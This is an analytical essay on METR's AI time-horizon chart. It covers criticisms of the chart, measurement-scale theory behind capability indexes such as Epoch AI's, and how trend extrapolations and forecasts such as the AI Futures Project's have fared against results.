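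Task length does not always predict success within software either. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price, which ought to reflect the hours involved, did not correlate with whether the model succeeded. Kwa says he still does not know why.

Fox has a better argument for paying attention to software. Much of AI research is programming, so an AI that programs well could speed up the development of later models. This makes software skill important for forecasting, but a software horizon still doesn't measure other abilities.

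Some commentators have taken the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing, as a measure of what AI can do. In a November 2026 headline, Faisal wrote that AI "can now finish a week's worth of human work". The New York Times described the horizon as the length of task that an agent could complete "reliably". METR replies that a horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can hand over every shorter task to AI. Some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures have serious consequences or are hard to detect.

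The same measured 50% horizon is good evidence for some uses and nearly worthless for others, depending on who checks the results. A reader who commented on Marcus's May essay pointed out that a programmer can run an agent, keep the good results and discard the rest. A 50% success rate may greatly help that programmer, but it would be disastrous for a company that sends the output straight to customers.

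Some commentators have read a single dot on the chart as a precise value. In autumn 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote, in One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, that in April an AI "could do 17 hours of human work". METR's figure for that model, Mythos Preview, was only a rough minimum of 16 hours. METR's February estimate for Opus 4.6, more than 14 hours, was no more certain, and Thompson cited it on 17 March, two weeks after METR had corrected the calculation behind it. Another mistake is to treat an old dot as current. King's letter gave "nearly an hour" as what AI could do "today", when that had been the record in early 2025.

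Some commentators have read a doubled time horizon as doubled automation. Sky News explained the trend as AI getting "twice as good" every seven months, and Mollick counted eight doublings in "the amount of work AI could do". Kwa explains why the saving in human labour can be much smaller. Suppose an engineer used to step in ten times during a project, for six minutes each time. A better agent needs help only five times, but its mistakes are harder to understand and take 12 minutes each, so the engineer still spends an hour. To convert a horizon into a speedup, researchers would have to measure how long people spend giving instructions, waiting, checking and writing code themselves, which METR's test does not record.

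### From "the chart is flawed" to "little is happening"

All five corrections make the chart less dramatic, and some readers conclude that AI progress is undramatic. The commenter who made the sensible point about checking also wrongly claimed that the logarithmic scale exaggerates the gains, and that an ordinary scale would show them to be steady and incremental. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, which looks far more abrupt on an ordinary scale. If Opus 4.6's 12 hours were 18 centimetres up the page on an ordinary scale, GPT-4's four minutes would be one millimetre up.

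In 2025, Marcus and Davis raised the more serious objection that the vertical axis "simply doesn't make much sense". They argued that the time a task takes depends on countless details. One reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks could take people 30 seconds on average and another 20 minutes, and GPT-4 might get half right on both. METR's "four minutes" for GPT-4 would then depend on which tasks METR happened to choose. They also asked where songwriting would go on such a scale, given that Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen spent about five years on "Hallelujah".

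METR's later work supports much of Marcus and Davis's criticism. If horizons differ by a factor of 100 between fields, no model has a single horizon for everything. But Marcus and Davis also concluded that using the graph to predict the abilities of future AI was misguided, and this goes too far. A measure with an arbitrary scale can still show a trend, provided the measure stays the same. Marcus and Davis were right that the tweets had no evidence for extending the trend beyond software, but some arrived a few months later. In July 2025, METR applied its method to other fields and found similar exponential trends, starting from different levels.

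Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, accepted the trend but disputed what people inferred from it. He noted that METR's tasks were tidy. On METR's messiness scale, which runs to 16, the longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. He also expected different skills to improve at different speeds. The evidence on this is mixed. METR found similar growth rates across fields, but Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training.

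Newman's other claim has held up less well. In 2025 he read METR's study as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts of AGI. If the time horizon doubled every seven months, it would take about four and a half years to grow from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes to a working month. At the 131-day doubling time that METR later measured for models since 2023, it would take less than three. Anyone who had used the slower rate to rule out early dates would have had to reconsider within a year.

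Witkin, the harshest critic, wrote in January 2026 that the chart "cannot be saved" and that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from it. Besides the problems with the human times, he worried that models had seen the answers. He checked 35 of the 46 task families from METR's largest collection and found 11 with public solutions and another ten with public tasks. Memorised answers would make models look more capable than they are, but they are unlikely to explain success on the much longer tasks that METR added in November.

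The 30% ceiling on messy tasks, which Witkin considered more realistic, also came from the models of early 2025. Todd had pointed out that models were improving at a similar rate on the messier tasks, but from a lower starting point. One reader replied to Witkin that the chart clearly contains some information, so it should change one's mind at least a little, and asked him to write down testable predictions.

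In May 2026, Marcus granted that Mythos was "awfully good at coding", but expected it to score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of the share of online jobs an AI can do. Because Marcus specified a model, a test and a threshold, his prediction is easier to check than most of the posts he was answering, though it does not cover later models.

He mainly warned against what he calls the "trillion pound baby" fallacy. A baby that doubles its weight in four months will not keep doubling until it leaves for college, and AI progress could likewise run short of energy, chips, or problems with checkable answers. He cited a joke on Twitter that horizons would reach 580 times the age of the universe. Getting there from 16 hours takes only 52 doublings, or about 30 years at seven months each, so the growth must stop at some point, but the argument doesn't establish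 when. It would have been just as valid when GPT-4's horizon was four minutes, and anyone who had expected growth to end there would have failed to predict more than seven doublings.

Marcus also objected that METR looked only at jobs of a day or two, while software engineers may oversee projects lasting months. A month earlier, METR had reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which AI agents completed some coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a program of 16,000 lines. Length alone was therefore no longer a good reason to think agents couldn't complete a project. But Cotra notes that agents do best on long projects when the specification is extremely precise, so a vague goal could still be a reason for doubt.

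MIT Technology Review returned to the chart on 20 November 2026, when METR published its update. According to Newsroom America's summary, the magazine now saw the central question as how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work where success is hard to measure. Both camps could cite the new results. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Kinniment and colleagues put both findings into their title, which describes capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Matt Putz, a co-author, expects trends on hard-to-measure tasks to remain difficult to establish.

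## Whether AI capability has a scale that can be projected

Marcus and Davis complained in 2025 that the vertical axis of METR's chart made little sense. In August 2026 the researcher Gregory Lewis extended the complaint to every common measure of AI progress, arguing that none has an axis on which equal distances represent equal gains in capability. A chart can still show that models are getting better, but the rate of improvement it shows, and whether that rate is increasing, depend partly on the choice of scale.

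### What "twice as capable" would require

An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the winner could be ahead by a second or a minute. On an *interval* scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts. In Celsius, for example, a rise from 20 to 30 degrees is half as large as a rise from 100 to 120. But zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A *ratio* scale has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another. In kelvins, which start at absolute zero, the same two temperatures are 293 and 283, so the warmer one is about 3.5% hotter.

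Exam marks are a ratio scale if we only want to count marks, but they are an ordinal scale for almost any other purpose. A pupil who gets six out of ten has 50% more marks than a pupil who gets four, but that doesn't make the first pupil 50% better at maths. With easier questions, the two might have scored nine and eight. The marks give some evidence about which pupil is better, but hardly any about how much better.

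Calling progress "accelerating" means comparing the gain in one period with the gain in another, which requires at least an interval scale. "Twice as capable" requires a scale with a true zero, as does "exponential", which means growing by the same percentage in every period.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most careful attempt so far to put all models on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on one formula:

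score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve METR uses for time horizons. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

*C*, *D* and α can't be observed directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores. In the paper, these were 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method therefore needs enough models tested on both old and new benchmarks to estimate how much harder the new ones are. It can then compare a model tested only on an old benchmark with one tested only on a new one.

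Many sets of values fit equally well. For example, adding ten to every *C* and every *D* changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark, to zero and its α to one. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI shifted and rescaled the numbers so that the two models score 130 and 150. GPT-5's percentage lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is meaningless because it depends on the choice of scale, and is 46% on the first and 15% on the second.

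The distances between models also come from the formula. On a benchmark with an α of one, the inverse of σ converts a score *p* into ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). This puts a model that scores 27% at about −1, one that scores 50% at 0, and one that scores 88% at about 2. The step from 27% to 50% is therefore about one unit, and the step from 50% to 88% is about two.

A different curve would give different steps from the same answers by the three models. If capability rose in a straight line with the score, the first step would be 23 points and the second 38, or 1.7 times as large. With a Gompertz curve, a lopsided S that rises quickly from zero and approaches 100% slowly, the second step would be 2.7 times the first.

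Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve because benchmark scores tend to follow a rough S-shape over time and as companies use more computing power. But the index also depends on the curve having the same shape on every benchmark, apart from shifting and stretching. Going from 27% to 50% has to represent about as much progress as going from 88% to 95%, whether the test is in geography or programming. Lewis points out that without this assumption, the data would determine only the order of the models.

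He doesn't make much of the choice of curve. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order, so another reasonable curve would change the gaps between neighbouring models but not the broad picture. He objects more to what people read into the intervals. Epoch AI calls the scale linear and writes that a ten-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it, but warns that other things people care about may not be linear in index points. That warning is important because no observation outside the benchmarks shows that two ten-point jumps are equal.

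### One picture on two axes

Charts of the two best-known measures look very different. The top score on the index has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, by 14 points a year compared with 6 before, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 update. That chart suggests steady improvement. METR's time horizon, plotted in hours on a linear scale, curves sharply upwards, which suggests explosive growth.

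Lewis argues that METR's plot of time horizons and Epoch AI's plot of index scores are roughly the same picture with a transformed vertical axis. METR's formula has the same form as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability, *C*, and the logarithm of the time humans take in place of difficulty, *D*. An index score therefore corresponds to the logarithm of a horizon. Plotting the horizon in hours raises two to the power of each value, which turns a nearly straight line into a roughly exponential curve.

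The data agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion on about 60% of the models that METR had measured and tested it on the rest:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

Index scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. In this formula, the horizon doubles each time *C* rises by 0.19. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 index points apart, or 0.84 on the original scale, so one doubling takes about four and a half index points. When Epoch AI launched the index, its rule of thumb was about five points per doubling.

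People apply this kind of conversion to the 80% horizon as well as the 50% one. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant's post from spring 2026, used Anthropic's version of the index to predict horizons for two models. Both kinds of horizon rose clearly with the index, but the 50% horizon followed it more closely. The predictions for Claude Opus 4.7 were 18.8 hours at 50% success and 2.6 hours at 80%. Those for Claude Mythos Preview were a little over twice as long, at 40.3 and 5.5 hours. Todd arrived at similar figures for Mythos in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* METR's later estimate for Mythos is too vague to test the 50% prediction.

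At five index points per doubling of the time horizon, a gain of 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. That is almost exactly the 131-day doubling time METR reported for models since 2023. The index and the horizon chart therefore show about the same rate of progress, and a reader who finds the first reassuring and the second terrifying is reacting to the difference in their axes.

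How large an advance looks also depends on the axis. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the index rose by five points, about a fifth of the gain from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. The 50% horizon rose from just under five hours to about 12, so in hours, that update added more than all earlier AI research combined. Lewis considers this absurd as a statement about capability, and it is hard to disagree. He concedes, however, that the estimates for Opus 4.6 are very uncertain and that the 80% horizon gained only 40% as many hours in this update as in all earlier progress.

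Lewis attributes the exponential trend to how long tasks take people. As a task gets harder for a person, the time they need grows exponentially. Someone who recalls a multiplication table in seconds might need weeks with a textbook to answer one question from a doctoral maths exam. Psychologists who model how long people take on test questions commonly assume this kind of relationship. If it holds for METR's tasks, steady gains in ability produce exponential gains in hours. Lewis admits that one could equally take hours as the real quantity and treat our sense of steady improvement as the distortion, and the data cannot show which view is right.

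### When two measures speed up together

Both measures appear to have sped up in 2024. Epoch AI reported that growth in its index rose by 90% in April, and called this consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons that October. The post *METR Time Horizons* used the index as a "sanity check" on the faster horizon trend. The index is a check only if the two measures could have failed independently, which Lewis doubts.

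Benchmark designers write tests that distinguish between current models. From 2024, they produced many new benchmarks in maths, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills companies were training reasoning models in. Adding these tests gives more weight in the index to what the new models do best, so their scores rise faster than they would have on the old mix of tests. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

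METR's test similarly joins short tasks to long ones. About a quarter of its tasks are very short, and most of the rest come from HCAST, a collection of longer tasks. A long task takes many small actions, so a slight improvement on each action can greatly raise the chance of finishing. Models that progress at a constant rate would then seem to speed up as they move from the short tasks to the long ones. Lewis found the bend in METR's scores at about that point. He also found that editing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task *lowers* its time horizon by about 25%. A single curve has to fit both kinds of task, and a perfect record on the short ones makes it steeper, so it drops to 50% success at a shorter task length.

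The best evidence against a pure artefact would be acceleration on a measure whose tasks stayed the same throughout. Epoch AI's April 2026 report included one candidate, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools. It showed no acceleration. Lewis counts this in his favour, but the result also fits Epoch AI's suggestion that companies had not trained models for such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

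The statistical evidence for an acceleration is also uncertain. When Ho and colleagues ran their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. On the real data it found a speed-up of 1.95 times, just below their threshold of two. A real acceleration in 2024 still seems likely, because reasoning models were a large change in how companies built AI. But the agreement between the index and the horizons is weaker evidence for it than agreement between two independent measurements would be. The join between short and long tasks cannot explain why horizons grew even faster in 2026, when every leading model was far past it, though the tasks METR added that November may have created another join.

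Other indexes change their tests even more openly. Artificial Analysis upgraded one component of its Intelligence Index and added another for version 4.3, days after announcing version 4.2 on 4 September 2026. A trend line through scores from different versions would partly reflect changes to the index itself.

### Whether the number measures capability at all

Even a perfect interval scale could measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is how far a test measures what it is named after. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, distinguishes validity from reliability, which is whether repeated measurements agree. For example, a bathroom scale can be highly reliable but has no validity as a test of intelligence.

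ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzle environments, is supposed to measure how efficiently AI learns new skills. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with OpenAI's own connecting software and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. If these are treated as ordinary scores in Epoch AI's formula, with α set to one, they are more than six units apart, twice the gap between the 88% and 27% models, even though both come from the same model on the same benchmark. Whether to credit the higher score to the model or to the software around it depends on what "learning new skills" means.

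A single number also hides uneven ability. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on two tests. The model scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition maths and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles. The average of the two, about half a standard deviation above people, describes neither result. Ho and colleagues found milder unevenness in Claude models, which did better on a programming benchmark than their overall scores implied and worse on one that uses images. They still found that one number predicts most benchmark scores well, which is good evidence for a general ability to do well on benchmarks but weaker evidence about work that no benchmark resembles.

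### What a forecast can do without

The strongest defense of METR's measure is that an hour of human work has meaning outside the test. Employers pay for work by the hour, so a model that can do 40-hour tasks can do more expensive work than one limited to four-hour tasks. METR also measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI has to infer it from models' scores. Lewis grants that "can do tasks twice as long" is not a crazy stand-in for "twice as productive".

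But a time horizon in hours holds only for the kind of task it was measured on. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks is about 20 times the figure for METR's suite, and considers a gap of well over 100 times plausible. Its author had expected a gap of about four times.

A second reply is that much of what people want to know requires only ranking the models. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change which of two models is ahead, or when a model first passed a given level. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and the first Chinese model above that in Epoch AI's data was GLM-5.1, in April 2026. That eight-month lag stays the same however the scale is stretched, but a different mix of benchmarks could change it, and the two scores are so close that GLM-5.1 may not actually be ahead.

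Future dates are harder to project because they depend on how the trend is assumed to grow. Suppose a model's horizon was four hours a year ago and is 16 hours now. If horizons grow by the same number of hours each year, they will reach 64 hours in four years. If they grow by the same factor, they will get there in one. The forecaster has to choose the axis on which the trend is straight, and can test that choice against past results without knowing what capability "really" is. The same results can be used to test whether the trend curves upwards even on a logarithmic axis.

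A forecaster can also predict a specific event without using a capability scale. The forecast "By the end of 2028 a public model will complete a month-long software project, from a written specification, that its client accepts" can be tested by checking whether it happened. Lewis's objection does not rule out claims about impact that rest on such a threshold. If an insurer can hand over claims processing once errors fall below 1%, a forecaster needs to predict when a system will reach that error rate, but doesn't need to know how many units of capability it will take.

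The shape of a capability curve does not show what shape its effects will take. The same models can be plotted as an exponential or a linear trend, so they support neither "capability is growing exponentially, so the economy will too" nor "progress is linear, so society will have time to adjust". The finding that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast also depends on equal intervals, because it compares two slopes on the company's version of the index. It is a fair description of those scores, but it does not mean that consequences will arrive 1.9 times as fast.

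Programming is already an example of how loosely measured capability and impact are connected. Several programmers told Lewis that they no longer write code by hand, which is a large change in how they work, but METR's curve stayed on trend during that change.

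## Extending the trend line, and how past extensions have fared

A projection from METR's chart needs a starting horizon, a target horizon and a doubling time. Reaching the target takes log₂(target / start) doublings, and multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the wait in months.

Suppose the time horizon was 16 hours in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching 167 hours, METR's figure for a working month, would require a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. How long that would take depends on whether the doubling time is the seven months from METR's original study, the roughly four months it found for models since 2023, or the 3.6 months from its November 2026 update.

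| Doubling time | Wait for a working month | Date | Projected horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months | April 2028 | 32 hours |
| 4 months | 14 months | June 2027 | 54 hours |
| 3.6 months | 12 months | April 2027 | 62 hours |

Faisal reported about 40 hours, a working week, for GPT-6 Astra in November. That falls between the slow projection and the two fast ones, but it doesn't settle which rate is right, because the earlier figure of 16 hours was a rough minimum and METR changed the tasks between the two measurements.

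The starting point is also a large source of error. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, as given in Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. That range spans 3.6 doublings, more than the distance from 16 hours to a working month. Starting from the bottom of the interval instead of the top moves the forecast date back by 13 months at the fast rate and 25 months at the slow one. A line through many models is steadier, but the newest models have the most influence on its current position. A wrong starting point moves every later date by the same amount, whereas the effect of a wrong doubling time grows with distance.

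### Three ways to continue the line

All of these projections keep the doubling time constant, which makes growth exponential. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity on a definite date. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the next took eight months, the following ones would take four, two, one and so on, and the horizon would become infinite after 16 months.

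Growth can also be faster than exponential in a milder way, with each doubling only slightly quicker than the last. One argument for expecting this is that an AI that could do everything people can do, however long it takes them, would by definition have an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is coming, the line has to bend upwards at some point. METR's Thomas Kwa considers this a good argument, but like Marcus's argument that growth must eventually stop, it doesn't establish when the change would happen.

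Cotra's more concrete reason is that longer projects are easier to divide. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, since each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long project is fairly easy to split, and a project of several years nearly always has to be. She compares such projects to a school test with a hundred questions, which is a hundred 30-second tasks. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might act as managers and divide up projects of any size, and the horizon would jump from weeks to years. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that no worker needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

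The case for levelling off is that something the growth depends on will run short, such as money, chips or training data. The usual curve for this is the logistic, in which growth slows in proportion to how much of the distance to a ceiling *K* the horizon *H* has already covered:

growth rate = *r*(1 − *H*/*K*)

On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 160 hours, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth when the horizon reaches 16 hours. A doubling time that began at 4 months is then 4.4 months, and the horizon is 10% below where a pure exponential would have put it. METR's confidence intervals are far too wide to show a 10% difference, so a chart that ends at 16 hours looks the same whether the ceiling is 160 hours, 160,000 hours or nonexistent. The bend would become easy to see only at around 80 hours, when the growth rate has halved. METR has not fitted a logistic partly because it has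 seen no slowdown, and because tiny changes in data from the early part of the curve produce very different ceilings.

An upward bend is almost as hard to detect in early data. With version 1.1 of its tasks, METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Faster-than-exponential growth would produce this pattern, but so would a single change around 2024 from one steady rate to a faster one, because each later period contains fewer of the slow years.

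The choice of tasks can also change the slope of the trend line. When METR moved to version 1.1, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the later ones makes the line steeper, even though the models themselves had not changed. METR also had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and these long tasks are the ones needed to detect any bend in the line.

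### The AI Futures Project's model

The shape of the curve matters most to people who extend it a long way. The AI Futures Project's model forecasts, among other things, the arrival of an automated coder. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a company building advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

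The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much "effective compute" an automated coder would need. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. The model's "doubling difficulty growth factor" parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the one before.

A simplified version in calendar time shows how much this number affects a forecast. Suppose the next doubling takes four months. If every later one does too, seven doublings take 28 months and 14 take 56. If each takes 10% less time than the last, seven take 21 months, 14 take 31, and infinitely many take only 40. If each takes 10% more, seven take 38 months and 14 take 112, almost seven years longer than if each took 10% less.

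According to Kwa, changing this one factor moves the model's date for the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data on what the factor should be. A reader who saw only the date might have thought it came from METR's measurements, when it came largely from a judgement about how the trend in those measurements would continue.

In August 2026 the project added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on uplift, or how much faster people work with AI than without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, guessed that AI was doubling coding speed, that the gain above normal speed was itself doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to 20 times normal speed. By those guesses, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

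This method depends less on the shape of the curve than on a starting value that is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated a speed of 1.04 times normal as roughly the lowest plausible value, while Anthropic's staff had estimated their own speed at about four times normal. With everything else unchanged, starting from the first value gives a wait of 44 months, and starting from the second gives 13 months.

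The project's dates have moved both later and earlier. Its scenario "AI 2027", published in April 2025, took 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding and take over its own development. At the end of December 2025, the project published a new model that pushed its dates back by about three years and put superintelligence in 2034. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted Kokotajlo as explaining that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. By April 2026, his median date for an automated coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

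The largest change came on 10 November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all the contributors to the new forecast now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody substantially and deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

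Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was already speeding up progress at the company by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. They then estimated the new date in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
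|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own speedup exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speedup per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
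| Keeping only those runs of the project's model that match the 1.7-fold speed | February 2027 |

The methods agree to within about a year and a half, but they are not independent, since most use recent data from one company. Some also use staff reports. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's employees put their speedup as high as twelvefold in informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

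The earliest date, February 2027, deserves the most suspicion. The forecasters got it by keeping only the few simulated futures in which progress had sped up enough. This makes sense if the model is right and something unlikely happened, but if the model is wrong, the remaining runs may also be wrong about what comes next. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had failed but could not reach a strong conclusion. Still, their update gives probabilities, dates and a condition, so anyone will be able to score it by January 2028.

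### What could be driving the trend

Knowing what caused the trend would help in choosing between these curves. The simplest candidate is computing power. According to *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons and the compute that companies used for AI both grew three- to fourfold a year until 2024. If compute was the cause, the trend should slow when companies can no longer keep multiplying their spending. According to the post's forecast, that will happen after 2030, when continuing would cost trillions of dollars.

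Since 2024, however, horizons have grown about tenfold a year without a matching jump in the growth of compute. The post attributes this to reinforcement learning. Companies at first used only a small share of their compute for it, so they could scale it up quickly without increasing the total much. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as total compute. The post therefore forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026 METR's doubling time showed no sign of one, though the forecast could still prove right in 2027.

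Another explanation is based on training data. If a long task is a series of *n* steps, and the agent has a probability *p* of failing at each one, its chance of completing the task is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Its horizon, the number of steps at which that chance falls to one half, is about 0.69/*p*. An agent that fails at 2% of steps has a horizon of about 34 steps, and one that fails at 1% has a horizon of about 69. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon, so exponential growth in horizons means that the failure rate is shrinking exponentially. This would happen if the failure rate fell by a fixed proportion each time the relevant training data doubled, and companies kept multiplying the data at a steady rate.

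The account fits one of METR's odder findings, that a model tends to pass a given task every time or never. Some tasks contain a step the model has not learned, so repeating the run doesn't help. The account also implies that the trend would slow if training data grew more slowly. Suppose the training exercises behind the recent trend have been growing tenfold a year, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. If their growth fell to fourfold a year, the doubling time would lengthen to 6 months. At 1.5-fold a year, roughly the rate at which chips improve, it would be 20 months. But nobody has good measurements of how much relevant data companies use, so for now these figures only illustrate the effect of a slowdown.

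Improvements outside the model may contribute too. Marcus thinks much of the progress in early 2026 came from tools such as code interpreters and programs that check a model's output. He points out that the chart doesn't show how the gains were made. A company can add a useful tool only once, so growth from this source may not continue at the same rate.

AI itself is the newest proposed cause of faster AI progress. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam summarises, find instead that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If AI is speeding up its own development, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, but if spending is driving the acceleration,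 progress will slow when growth in spending slows.

These explanations have different warning signs, and a chart of horizons against dates shows none of them. Moore's law has the same weakness. Wright's law holds that the cost of a product falls by a similar percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Someone using it can expect costs to fall more slowly when production slows, a warning that a record of yearly cost declines doesn't give. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to progress in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But METR's understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the study, and it had no confidence in this conclusion.

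Knowing what drives a trend does not guarantee an accurate date either. Cotra's 2020 forecast, "Biological Anchors", started from the cause of AI progress, compute, instead of the trend. She estimated how fast effective compute was growing, used biological comparisons, such as the computing power of the human brain, to guess how much AGI would need, and calculated when available compute would reach that amount. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with being right that more compute would bring the gains, and about most of the assumptions that critics attacked. But her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about 20 years too late.

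### Forecasts of test results

Kwa's long-run projection has been too slow so far. In January 2026 he still considered the most important results of METR's study to be a doubling time of six to seven months and a month-long horizon in 2030. But horizons had already grown about sixfold in the nine months since the study, doubling every three and a half months. On the original trend, the horizon would have grown from 50 minutes in February 2025 to just under seven hours in November 2026. The reported figure was about 40 hours. A working month is two doublings from there, so even at seven months per doubling, horizons would reach it in early 2028.

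Cotra's forecast of January 2026 was closer. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because the trend might have sped up, she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. In March she called this much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it. If the "working week" given for GPT-6 Astra in November means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the result was at her original 80th percentile. Unless a much stronger model appears in December, her March guess will be further off than her January forecast.

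Forecasts a few weeks ahead are easier, but METR's measurements may be too imprecise to score them. On 7 April 2026, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used the capability scores of earlier models to project a 50% horizon of 16 hours for Mythos Preview. METR's estimate a month later was at least 16 hours, but its interval of 8.5 to 55 hours also included the statistical consultant's prediction of 40.3. The 80% horizon is a more useful check because METR could measure it better. The consultant had predicted 5.5 hours, and Naam puts the result at about four.

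In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own "AI 2027" scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised that estimate to about 75%. In the scenario, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence takes up the year 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

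Individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. For coding horizons, the grade depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80% horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace the forecasters had intended, but at only 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error and was the only version most readers had seen.

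The broadest record is Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which covers 18 months of forecasts, including his own mistakes. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
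| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
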